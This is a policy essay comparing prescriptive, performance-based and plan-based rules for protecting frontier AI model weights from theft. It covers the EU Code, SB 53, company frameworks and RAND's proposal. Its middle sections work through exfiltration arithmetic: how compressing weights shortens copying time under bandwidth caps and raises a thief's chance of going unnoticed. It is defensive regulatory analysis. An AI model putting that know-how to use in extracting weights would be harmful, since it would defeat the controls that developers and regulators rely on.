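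The Code is therefore mostly a plan-based rule with a prescriptive list and an equivalence clause. It has no fixed security levels. Companies define their own risk tiers and may add security in stages as their models improve. Apart from a few that mention insiders, the objectives don't say which attackers a measure must stop, so how good a substitute must be depends largely on the Security Goal. If the goal names only criminals and disgruntled staff, the company can justify an alternative that would not stop a state.

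Two features should help the Code stay current. It defines "appropriate" measures partly by current best practice and the state of the art, so the requirements can become stricter without an amendment. It also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it. This exemption will automatically cover more models as open models improve. It will be hard to apply to a model that is weaker than an open one in most ways but better at designing pathogens, for example.

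The AI Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls were due to start a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and recruit faster. They also wanted the Code reviewed about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A regulator needs more expertise to judge security goals that companies write themselves than to check a fixed list.

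### California: publish an approach and follow it

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, covers "large frontier developers". These have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. The seventh is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

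This is a plan-based rule, but no official has to approve the framework. The law also doesn't specify which attackers to defend against, which controls to use or what level of protection to reach. A company could apparently satisfy the security item by accurately describing weak practices.

The words "implement, comply with" turn a company's own promise into a legal duty. If a company's framework requires two people to approve every copy of the weights and one person makes a copy alone, the company has broken the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. The risk of a penalty may encourage companies to promise less. They can revise a framework at any time, as long as they publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.

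A company may also redact anything that would endanger its cybersecurity or reveal trade secrets, which is reasonable because a detailed description of its defences would help a thief. But the company only has to publish the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, and it keeps the full text itself for five years, whereas under TSA's directive officials read the confidential plan.

The law also does not define "unreleased." The word most naturally describes weights that the developer has not published, but a company might argue that it has "released" a model once customers can use it online. That reading would exclude some of the weights most worth stealing.

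SB 53 is weaker still on reporting thefts. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury" or leads to another listed harm. A company that discovers a theft that has caused no such harm may therefore have no duty to tell the state. The EU Code gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including the exfiltration of weights.

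The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law "lacks updateability" and that agencies should be able to write and enforce standards, including minimum safety measures. From 2027, a state department must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but the legislature has to make them. The criticism applies well to the law's compute and revenue thresholds. The security item contains no technical content, so it is unlikely to go out of date but also guarantees very little.

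### What the companies promise

Developers' own frameworks are more specific than SB 53, though the companies can change them at will.

Anthropic made much the same change as TSA. Its first policy, in 2023, defined safety levels by listing required controls. In October 2024 it made the requirements for its third level, ASL-3, "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", so that it could adapt as its understanding of the risks improved. Anthropic moved the controls it planned to use into a separate, non-binding description. These controls included approval by several people for temporary access to weights, a ban on unapproved software on staff computers, and fake weight files as traps for intruders.

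In May 2025 Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard by narrowing the set of attackers it covers. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control, and a revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasoning in its changelog. The weapons threat behind ASL-3 depends on many people using an unguarded model, which the company thought more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft. The company also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights. But one thief can post the weights online, which would give many people the unguarded model.

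The episode shows how much a performance-based standard depends on its description of the attacker. Anthropic lowered the requirement without removing any controls, so a reader who checked only the controls would have noticed no change.

The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, went further. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic had previously committed to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. In the July 2026 version, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for those that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone. For the weapons threshold, it plans to apply protections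 at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The company has a commercial interest in not promising to pause, but its argument supports a legal minimum for all developers, and it says that third parties should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. Anthropic also keeps some conditional commitments. For example, if it had strong evidence that all its leading competitors could contain catastrophic risk, it would delay its own development until its protections matched theirs.

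Version 3.4 calls a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid". It focuses instead on what argument a developer should make and which attackers that argument should address.

Google has moved the other way. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its framework, one for each "critical capability level", the point at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) came out in April 2026. According to a summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it raises the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop similar attackers, so SL2+ probably provides some of SL3's protection without all of its controls. Google DeepMind also added earlier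 warning levels, which trigger an assessment before a model becomes critically dangerous.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model with High capability before deploying it. At the Critical threshold, the requirement also applies during development. The rule states a result but doesn't specify which attacker to defend against. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, reaching High capability triggers security controls, but the framework had not yet specified the responses at Critical.

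That gap became more important in 2026, as OpenAI's Astra model approached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI described monitoring all the model's work as an agent and recommended security controls for outside testers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company had paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. These steps do more to control the model's behaviour than to protect its weights from outsiders.

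Companies also keep some promises out of the documents that the law covers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI says there that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document. If a company promises more in its voluntary policy than in its legal document, California's duty to comply probably covers only the promises in the legal document.

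### RAND's proposal for a federal regime

The government could also set the level itself. In 2025, Mitch and colleagues at RAND developed such a regime, called SAFE-AI, as the strictest of four options. They present it as an illustration and do not recommend that Congress adopt it.

Under one proposal, Congress would make the Commerce Department's AI centre a regulator. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would sort developers into tiers by setting thresholds for the amount of computing used in training.

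| Tier | Training operations | Security duties | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high risk | More than 10^26 | Fixed baseline, plus outcomes that defend against nation-states; a security plan | Regular audits, government penetration tests, continuous reporting |
| 2, medium risk | 10^23 to 10^26 | Fixed baseline; a security plan | Yearly audits |
| 3, low risk | Less than 10^23 | Fixed baseline; registration of models | The developer certifies itself |

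The baseline would be prescriptive, specifying both the controls and how to implement them. Mitch and colleagues suggest that these could generally align with SL3. Above the baseline, performance standards at about SL3 to SL4 would apply. In their example, a developer must prevent "sophisticated nation-state actors" from accessing, copying or tampering with the weights, but may choose how to do so.

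In the upper two tiers, a developer would assess its weaknesses, including those involving staff and suppliers, and write a security plan for the regulator's approval. It would report significant incidents within 72 hours and submit a quarterly security summary. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) or CISA, who already test defence contractors' systems, could run the penetration tests. Unlike the chemical inspectors, officials would then know whether an attack had worked.

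A developer that failed an audit would first get a correction plan and perhaps 30 days to fix critical failures or 90 days to fix moderate ones. If it did not act, it would face fines ranging from $100,000 for poor documentation to at least $10 million, plus a daily charge, for systemic failures. The total would be capped at perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. For repeated or severe violations, the regulator could halt training or deployment.

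Experts disagree over RAND's SL4 and SL5 lists, so a fixed list would be hard to defend at those levels, and the mix of prescriptive and performance-based rules suits them better. The weak point is the bottom tier, because SL3's controlled interfaces and regular staff screening make no sense for a model trained with less than 10^23 operations. A regulator would need a lighter baseline for that tier, perhaps SL1. The baseline also depends on NIST standards for AI security that do not exist yet.

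The second of RAND's four options would use the security levels more directly. Developers that want to sell to federal agencies would need SL1 to SL3 for models that handle less sensitive data, SL4 for national security systems, and SL5 for secret and top-secret work. The required level would depend on the customer's data and decisions, so a dangerous model with no sensitive government customers would not have to meet the higher levels.

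### Who chooses the level, and whether compute is a good guide

The texts differ most in who decides how strong an attacker the developer must stop.

| Text | Operative words | Style | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | "threat actors", objectives, or alternatives that achieve them | Plan-based, with a list and an equivalence clause | The company |
| SB 53 | "write, implement, comply with" | Plan-based, without review | Nobody |
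| Anthropic, July 2026 | "a strong argument"; "RAND SL4" for the industry | Performance-based | The company |
| Google, April 2026 | "Security Level 2+" | Performance-based | The company |
| OpenAI, 2025 | risks "sufficiently minimized" | Performance-based | The company |
| RAND's SAFE-AI | fixed baseline; stop "nation-state actors" | All three | The government, by training compute |

Only SAFE-AI would take the choice away from the company, and it sets its tiers by training compute alone. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and an outsider can check it against records of the chips used. Laws need a test that companies can apply in advance, and SB 53 directs the state to prefer definitions with both qualities. Mitch and colleagues use compute as a rough proxy for the breadth and depth of a model's abilities.

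Harm from theft depends on something else, which is what a thief can do with the stolen model that was not possible before. Compute misses this in several ways:

- Better training methods get the same ability from less compute. A fixed threshold therefore lets in more dangerous models below the line as methods improve.
- A threshold also catches more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. The Code's lead drafters expected 5 to 15 companies to have these duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the line within a few years.
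- A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards the total, but its text does not clearly count the computing spent on the larger model.
- A stolen model adds little harm if anyone can download a better one, however much computing went into it.

The worst case is a small model with dangerous abilities. It would fall in a low tier, and its weights would be the easiest to copy out, because limits on outgoing data work only when the file is large. SAFE-AI's tiers are also very wide. Tier 2 spans a thousandfold range, and Tier 1 will no longer distinguish between leading developers once they all pass 10^26.

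The thresholds differ. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to carry systemic risk in Europe, fall outside SB 53, and belong to RAND's middle tier, with a yearly audit.

Tests of what a model can do measure harm better than compute does, and the company frameworks already use them. But a developer can test a model fully only after most of the training, when the weights already exist and can be stolen. The developer also usually runs the tests. A workable rule would use compute to set a provisional level during training, then raise or lower it based on tests that the regulator checks. The EU's comparison with open models could be one ground for lowering it. The EU drafters suggested a similar approach, with thresholds based partly on capability and a quick way to contest the presumption.

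### The federal position in December 2026

No published federal rule appears to require AI developers to protect their weights to any particular standard. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, deals mainly with the cyber abilities of AI models and with access to them before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing, according to *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

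Under the order, the NSA and CISA develop a classified test for advanced cyber abilities in AI models. Developers of models that pass the threshold ("covered frontier models") may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The government also asks them to help choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get early access to strengthen their defences. Participation is voluntary. The order also covers federal systems, sharing information about software flaws and prosecuting AI-assisted hacking, but the summary does not include a duty to secure model weights.

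The administration had still not published the resulting framework on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share models with other governments. The title reflects a suspicion that a voluntary process has become compulsory in practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the test and decides which models meet it, and that the order has no public criteria for trusted partners. The paper proposes that independent research centres act as assessors and that NIST publish criteria.

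Even a strict and transparent version of this process would be a release review and would not require developers to secure their weights. The government looks at what a finished model can do and who should have it first. A thief can steal the weights months earlier, and a company that uses its best model only internally would never reach the review, although that model's weights may be its most valuable. The review could still help set security requirements, because the classified test sorts models by a dangerous ability and the same result could decide how much protection the weights need. Early access also carries a risk, because any partner that received a copy of the weights would have to protect them as well as the developer does.

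Federal purchasing does not close the gap either. Mitch and colleagues noted in 2025 that agencies can use leading models through government-approved cloud services, but that the developers do not have to apply the full set of security controls to the internal systems where they build those models.

A federal statute could change this, but its effect on the security of weights would depend on the approach Congress took. Americans for Responsible Innovation has campaigned on this choice, opposing the use of SB 53 as a national standard. A federal copy of SB 53 would require every large developer to describe its security but would not specify which attackers that security has to stop.

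## One requirement written in each style, at three security levels

A federal statute that named the attackers would still need wording for each duty. The three styles are easy to compare on the duty to limit how fast data may leave the network that holds the weights, because that limit is a number. RAND recommends such limits from SL3 upwards, and the SL5 draft makes one the last line of defence but leaves the figure blank.

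### The drafts

A regulator could write the duty like this:

- Prescriptive: "The company shall limit all traffic leaving the protected network, added together, to the rate set for its security level."
- Performance-based: "The attacker set for the company's security level shall not be able to copy a usable version of the weights out of the protected network before the company detects and stops the copying."
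- Plan-based: "The company shall work out how the attacker set for its security level could copy the weights out of the protected network, write a plan to prevent this, submit the plan to the regulator for approval, and follow the approved plan."

The three security levels then differ as follows.

| Level | Rate in the prescriptive draft | Attacker in the other two drafts | Who reviews the plan |
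|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 1 megabit per second | Ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | The regulator's staff |
| SL4 | 100 kilobits per second | A hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's help | The regulator's staff and government cyber specialists |
| SL5 | 10 kilobits per second | A thousand specialists with several years and $1 billion | Intelligence agency specialists, before any weights enter the network |

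The attackers come from RAND's scale, but the rates are assumptions for illustration, and they are loose. A cap of 1 megabit per second lets out nearly 4 terabytes a year, or about four copies of a 1-terabyte model, while one of RAND's suggestions for SL3 is 1 percent of the file's size a year. A company with the 1-megabit cap has to notice a theft within weeks.

The performance-based draft needs one more change at SL5. An attacker with a thousand specialists may be able to silence the alarms, so a company cannot count on detecting the theft. Thiergart and colleagues want their limit to hold even if the theft goes undetected. At this level the draft could end with "while the weights are still worth stealing, even if the company detects nothing".

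### How the cap loses its value

A 1-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit per second, a thief needs 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to copy it. Compressing the model to a quarter of its size first would cut this to about 23 days. RAND advises companies to assume that as little as a tenth of the file may be useful to a thief, and copying that much would take about 9 days without compression.

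| Cap | Whole file | Compressed to a quarter | Compressed to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 9 days |
| SL4: 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 231 days | 93 days |
| SL5: 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 6.3 years | 2.5 years |

The SL4 attacker has about a year. The cap would stop this attacker from stealing the whole file in that time, but a copy compressed to a quarter of the size would be out in less than eight months. Better compression could therefore reduce the rule's protection below the intended security level even if every company complied.

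Compression also makes the thief harder to catch (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026). If the company has a 3 percent chance of noticing the copying on any given day, a thief who needs 93 days has about a 6 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, and one who needs 23 days has about a 50 percent chance.

The cap can also become too strict. If the model grows to 5 terabytes, copying the file at 1 megabit per second takes 463 days, and the company's researchers have a slower network than necessary. A cap set as a percentage of the file's size, like RAND's for SL4, solves this problem but not the compression problem.

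Under the performance-based draft, the company has to compare the time it needs to detect and stop a theft with the time a thief needs to copy the smallest usable version of the weights. If it needs 30 days, it complies as long as the copying takes 93 days. It stops complying when somebody shows that a quarter-size copy works, because that copy takes only about 23 days. It can comply again, without any action by the legislature, by lowering its cap to about 0.77 megabits per second, which stretches the copying to 30 days, or by detecting and stopping a theft in less than 23 days. It will want some margin in either case.

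The performance-based draft also gives the company a reason to use better methods. Assuming four bytes of text per token, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second. That is plenty for a research team, but it would serve only about 600 people at once at 50 tokens a second each, so a popular chatbot could not run behind this cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing AI-written text, notes that text compresses much better than weights, so a company can set a stricter cap for the same amount of useful output. The paper also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a very narrow connection, where it answers short questions from a weaker model that writes the full text for customers. A company under the prescriptive draft could do this too, but going below the required rate would not help it comply.

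None of the drafts protects the research ideas behind a model. Even at the SL5 cap, sending out ten kilobytes of notes on a training method would take eight seconds.

### What the performance-based draft costs to verify

An inspector can check the prescriptive draft with a meter on the outgoing connections. To check the performance-based draft, the inspector needs three facts, only one of which comes from a meter.

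1. The actual rate at which data can leave, which the inspector can measure.
2. The size of the smallest usable copy. Somebody has to compress the model in several ways and judge whether each result is still good enough to be worth stealing. The company's own researchers know most about this, and they have an interest in finding that compression ruins the model.
3. The time the company needs to detect and stop the copying. Records of past thefts give a flattering answer, because they leave out every theft that the company never noticed.

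The only direct way to measure detection time is to stage thefts, for example with a dummy file the size of the smallest usable copy of the weights. If the company claims to catch a thief within 30 days, one staged theft can last 30 days, and 20 in a row would take about 20 months. Running many at once is faster, but the security staff will notice the unusual activity, so the tests no longer measure how quickly the company detects theft in an ordinary month.

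Faithful tests are also expensive. A test team with the SL3 attacker's full budget would spend $1 million per attempt, or $20 million for 20 attempts. At SL5, 20 attempts would cost $20 billion. Testers can save most of the money by starting inside, with an ordinary employee's account or a program already running on one server. This measures how well the limit and the alarms work, but not how hard it is to get in.

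### Judging the drafts

Five questions bring out the practical differences.

| Question | Prescriptive | Performance-based | Plan-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company tell that it complies? | Yes, by reading the meter | Only by estimating | Yes, once it has an approved plan |
| Can an inspector prove that it does not? | Yes, with one reading above the cap | Yes, if a staged theft succeeds | Yes, if the company departs from its plan, but not if the plan is weak |
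| Does the text separate the levels? | Yes, but somebody has to match each rate to an attacker | Yes, through the attacker | Only if the text names the attacker |
| How fast can it be changed? | As fast as the rule-maker can amend it | It seldom needs changing | As fast as the regulator can approve an amendment |
| Who must be competent? | The people who set the rates | The company and the testers | The company and the reviewers |

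The prescriptive draft does best on the first two questions, which matter most to small companies and their lawyers. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the prescriptive US rules for contractors who hold classified information were easy to understand and follow because they left little to interpretation. Small health care providers reported trouble with the risk assessments that US health privacy law requires them to do themselves, because they lacked the expertise.

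The prescriptive draft's weakness is that its rates may be slow to change. If they are set in a statute or an industry standard, a change can take years, and the revision of the grid's standards for virtual machines took twelve. Letting an agency change the rates by notice mostly solves this problem, though someone still has to recognize when a rate has become too loose.

An inspector can enforce the performance-based draft only when a test attack succeeds, and the company may then argue that the testers were more skilled than the attacker the rule describes. Courts would have to decide what "ten experienced professionals" could do, and "usable version" is also open to dispute. A legislator could tighten the wording, for example by defining the smallest usable copy as a tenth of the file, but each added figure makes the rule more likely to go out of date, as a fixed cap does.

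Under the plan-based draft, the reviewer and the company settle these arguments when the plan is approved. They set the size of the smallest copy, the cap and the detection time, and afterwards both know what compliance means.

### Results that nobody can see

The main objection to performance-based rules is that somebody must be able to observe the result, and a theft of weights may never be discovered. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) summarises a workshop where US regulators and researchers discussed the difficulty of observing results. Participants agreed that performance-based rules work well when officials can measure performance, as with a monitor that reads a smokestack's emissions all day. For rare disasters such as a nuclear accident, officials have to predict performance from a model that depends on assumptions. One participant feared "legitimate self-delusion",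 in which companies interpret their own models favourably. An AI developer that estimates its own detection time would face the same temptation.

Cary Coglianese, who also wrote on plan-based rules with Lazer, lists further pitfalls in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). Two of them apply to the cap on outgoing data:

- Companies can game the measurement. Volkswagen evaded the US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years, using software that recognised an official emissions test. A developer that knows which week the testers are coming could staff its alarm room accordingly.
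- A rule with a single goal can make something else worse. US regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults could not open them easily either, and some left them open, which put children at risk again. A strict limit on network traffic could similarly lead staff to carry data out on storage devices, which thieves can steal or swap.

The objection also applies to prescriptive rules, though less visibly. Some participants at the workshop said such rules could be a "fig leaf", because nobody may know what level of performance they achieve. The prescriptive draft makes compliance easier to observe, since a meter can show that a company stays under 1 megabit per second. But the meter can't show whether that cap would stop a criminal gang, and a theft under the cap is no easier to detect than one without a cap.

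### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code that took effect on 1 January 1993. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the change was meant to encourage innovation and efficiency in the building sector. It also meant that officials had to approve results they could not see.

Mumford (2011), in *Best Practice Regulation*, describes two ways a builder could comply with the code. The builder could follow an "acceptable solution", one of the old prescriptive standards, which automatically counted as compliance. Or the builder could propose an "alternative solution", a one-off design, and the local authority had to decide whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that it met the code. The code's requirements were sometimes quite general.

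Builders in a wet climate combined a new kind of seamless outer wall with untreated timber and complicated designs. Water got in and the timber rotted, affecting at least 42,000 homes and costing at least NZ$11.3 billion. *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (Mosley, 2025) cites a higher estimate of NZ$23 billion for 89,000 buildings.

Mumford finds that officials lacked the expertise to make these judgements, and that nobody formally assessed the risks of the new walls. Information about leaks also reached the rule-makers too slowly. *Weathertight Buildings and Performance-Based Regulation* likewise blames weak feedback from local authorities and unclear responsibility for spotting failures. Some buildings would have leaked under any code, but under this one the same mistake continued for years in thousands of homes.

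The type of rule was one of several causes. Mosley also blames a 1995 change to the timber standard that allowed untreated pine, the end of a government training scheme for builders, and inspections that authorities never completed. The timber standard was a detailed technical document, so a bad prescriptive rule contributed to the damage.

The case resembles weight security in the delay before anyone sees the harm. Mosley describes a complex of 61 townhouses in Auckland, built around 2000, whose systemic defects came to light in 2024, long after a ten-year limit on legal claims had passed. But rot eventually shows, and an owner can find it by opening the wall. A developer has no equivalent check, because the evidence of a theft is on somebody else's computer. A weight-security regulator would therefore get even less feedback than New Zealand's officials did, unless it created some by testing.

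### What attack tests can prove

If testers get the dummy file out before an alarm goes off, the company does not meet the performance-based draft, and it knows where to start repairs. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the company does meet it.

Suppose testers make 20 independent attempts and all fail. If each attempt had a 14 percent chance of success, 20 failures in a row would still happen about 5 percent of the time, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. At 95 percent confidence, the tests therefore rule out only breach rates above about 14 percent. Ruling out lower rates would take many more tests.

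| Independent attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest breach rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 14 | About 19 percent |
| 20 | About 14 percent |
| 59 | About 5 percent |
| 299 | About 1 percent |

Real attackers also try more than once, and at a breach rate of 14 percent ten attempts give them about a 78 percent chance.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the attempts are independent. A team that tries the same few methods 20 times learns little from the last 15. The company also changes its network between tests, so a year-old attempt is weaker evidence about the current network.

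More seriously, the figures apply only to attackers no more capable than the testers. Twenty failed attempts to break in by a commercial security firm may be strong evidence that a system can keep out criminals, but almost no evidence that it can keep out a foreign intelligence service that holds unpublished software flaws. RAND's list for SL2 already requires a review and penetration test by an accredited outside organisation before the company treats its system as secure. For SL4 and SL5, the only suitable testers in the United States are probably government teams, and they would have to use some of their secret methods on a private company's network.

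Poor testers can do harm by certifying insecure companies. Mitch and colleagues cite an evaluation of the automated scanners that check whether shops protect payment card data. Some scanners did not consistently detect known flaws, and companies with serious unresolved weaknesses received certificates.

But having no outside check is worse. US health officials at first relied mainly on companies to assess their own protection of patient records. When the officials began auditing a sample, they found widespread non-compliance, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. A 2019 Defense Department audit similarly found that some contractors that had vouched for their own security did not use multi-factor authentication.

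Tests are therefore most useful for finding faults and checking a company's claims about itself. They also produce the feedback that New Zealand lacked, if somebody collects the results.

### The card industry's equivalence clause

The pipeline and grid regulators both had trouble administering an equivalence clause. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) has a more developed version. The standard applies to shops, banks and payment processors that handle card data.

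PCI DSS states each requirement both as a control to carry out and as an objective to meet. Since version 4.0, a company may choose the "customized approach" and meet the objective in its own way. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0* guidance, this approach is for companies that could follow the stated control but prefer another method. The standard also has an older exception, called a compensating control, for companies that cannot meet a requirement as written because of a constraint.

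Goodspeed (2022), in *PCI DSS v4.0*, sets out who does what:

1. The company describes its own control and explains how it meets the objective.
2. It analyses the risks and shows that its control protects the data at least as well as the stated one.
3. It tests the control and explains how it will keep checking that the control works.
4. An outside assessor reads all this, devises new tests for this particular control, and carries them out.
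5. An assessor who helped to design the control may not write its tests or assess it.

Senior managers must approve the documents, and the company must repeat the risk analysis at least every 12 months, according to WithPCI's copy of the standard. The PCI Security Standards Council recommends the approach only for companies with mature risk management. It warns that the approach takes more work at the start and does not excuse a company that finds during an assessment that it has missed a requirement.

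The stated objective is the most useful part for a rule on weights, because it shows everyone what a substitute has to achieve. For the cap, the control would be "1 megabit per second" and the objective would be "copying a usable version takes longer than detection and response". In 2021, pipeline operators complained that they did not know how TSA would judge their alternatives. A published objective would have partly addressed that complaint.

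The card industry's approach is weaker for AI for two reasons. Criminals who steal card numbers usually spend money with them, so banks find out and can trace the leak to a shop, and assessors can learn from those cases which controls fail. A stolen AI model may leave no such trail. The card industry also has many qualified assessors who work on similar systems, while few people have tested a network built to contain model weights.

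### A layered rule

A legislator could combine the three drafts as layers of one rule for weights. Coglianese and Nash's workshop summary describes a precedent from rail safety, where US rules require a particular design for absorbing crash force and also set how much force the train car must absorb in a test.

| Layer | What it would contain for this duty | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The performance-based draft, with an attacker for each level | The legislature |
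| Dated annex | A cap for each level, with the model size, compression and detection time it assumes | An agency, on a fixed schedule |
| Equivalence clause | Permission to replace the cap with anything that meets the stated objective, after the company's own tests and with a report to the regulator | The company, subject to objection |
| Approved plan | The company's actual connections, caps, alarms and response times | The company, with the regulator's approval |
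| Tests | Staged thefts by independent testers, who time both the copying and the response | The regulator, which picks the testers |

Suppose the annex sets a cap of 1 megabit per second at SL3 and states that it assumes a 1-terabyte model, no compression, and detection within 30 days. A researcher then shows that a quarter-size copy works almost as well. Anyone who reads the annex can see that the no-compression assumption has failed. The agency may take months to amend the annex, but the duty in the statute already applies, so companies have to act at once. One company lowers its cap, while another puts its best model behind a weaker one, reports this as a substitute, and has an assessor test it. The reports and test results then help the agency write the next annex.

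The annex's legal effect should depend on the security level. At SL3, a company that follows an up-to-date annex could count as compliant, which would give smaller developers the certainty they want. At SL4 and SL5, the annex should set only a minimum, because the experts RAND consulted disagree about the lists for those levels and a state attacker can study a published list for gaps.

The combination resembles RAND's SAFE-AI proposal. The additions are an annex that states its assumptions and an equivalence clause with a written objective.

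### Where the layers could fail

New Zealand's code had a similar structure. It set required results, listed accepted methods, and allowed departures from the list. That structure is not enough on its own, because the outcome depended on whether the people who approved departures understood them and whether news of failures reached the rule-makers. A weight-security regulator with too few experts would repeat New Zealand's mistake.

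Several other weak points appear in the American cases:

- Requests for substitutes can pile up, as they did at TSA. Letting companies report them afterwards, as FERC chose for the grid, works only if somebody reads the reports.
- An annex can go stale, as the chemical guidance did. An expiry date forces a review, but if nobody completes the review, the companies are left with no list at all. An expired annex could remain the minimum while no longer counting as proof of compliance, so companies would want the agency to finish its work.
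- An approved plan can take the place of the result. If following the plan protects a company from every penalty, the duty in the statute means little. If it gives no protection, companies will not describe their weaknesses honestly in a plan. A compromise is to spare a company that followed its plan and reported a breach promptly, and to penalise one that hid the breach or failed to repair the weakness.
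- Tests can become softer over time, as the nuclear mock assaults may once the plants run them. A statute could stop this by barring developers from choosing or paying their own testers directly.

A layered rule is also more work for everyone than a single list. This is probably acceptable for a handful of large developers, since one security level can mean tens of millions of dollars in tests. A layered rule would make little sense for a company whose model is no better than one anyone can download.

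### No data to compare the styles

The argument for layers rests on a few cases, because nobody has measured which style of rule protects best. Mitch and colleagues reviewed a set of US regimes but could not draw firm conclusions about which approach gives the best security. They attribute this to a lack of public data on how secure the regulated companies are.

The gap extends beyond cybersecurity. Before publishing in 2003, Coglianese and Nash searched the academic literature and asked colleagues and an international mailing list of regulation specialists for any systematic study comparing performance-based rules with other kinds, but found none. In 2017 Coglianese still wrote that "surprisingly little" was known about how performance standards work in practice. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) concludes that governments should look at how each alternative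 would be enforced, not that they should avoid performance-based rules.

A regulator of AI developers could collect better evidence from the start. For every staged theft, it could record which style of rule covered the tested control, how long the copying took and how long the company took to respond. It could then publish yearly totals without naming companies. With only a few developers, the totals would take years to show a difference between the styles, but they would show much sooner whether companies detect thefts as fast as they committed to in their plans.
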